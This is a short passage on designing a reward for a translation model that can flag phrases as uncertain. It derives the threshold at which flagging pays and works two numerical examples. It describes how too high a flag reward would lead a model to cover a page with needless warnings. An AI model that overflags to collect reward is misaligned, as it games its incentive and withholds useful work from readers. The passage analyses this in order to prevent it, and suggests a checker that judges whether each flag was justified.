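A reward for disclosure has to be set with care. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct translation of a phrase, loses $c$ for a wrong one, and earns $r$ if it flags the phrase as uncertain. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, translating without a flag earns $q-c(1-q)$ on average, so flagging pays when

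$$q<\frac{r+c}{1+c}.$$

If errors carry no penalty and flags carry no reward, the model never flags anything. With an error penalty of $c=3$ and a flag reward of $r=0.5$, it flags every phrase on which it is less than 87.5% sure, which seems reasonable for a medical text. Raising $r$ to 0.9 raises the threshold to 97.5%, and the reader faces a page of warnings. The reward should therefore also depend on whether the flag was justified, which a bilingual checker can judge by comparing the phrase with its source.
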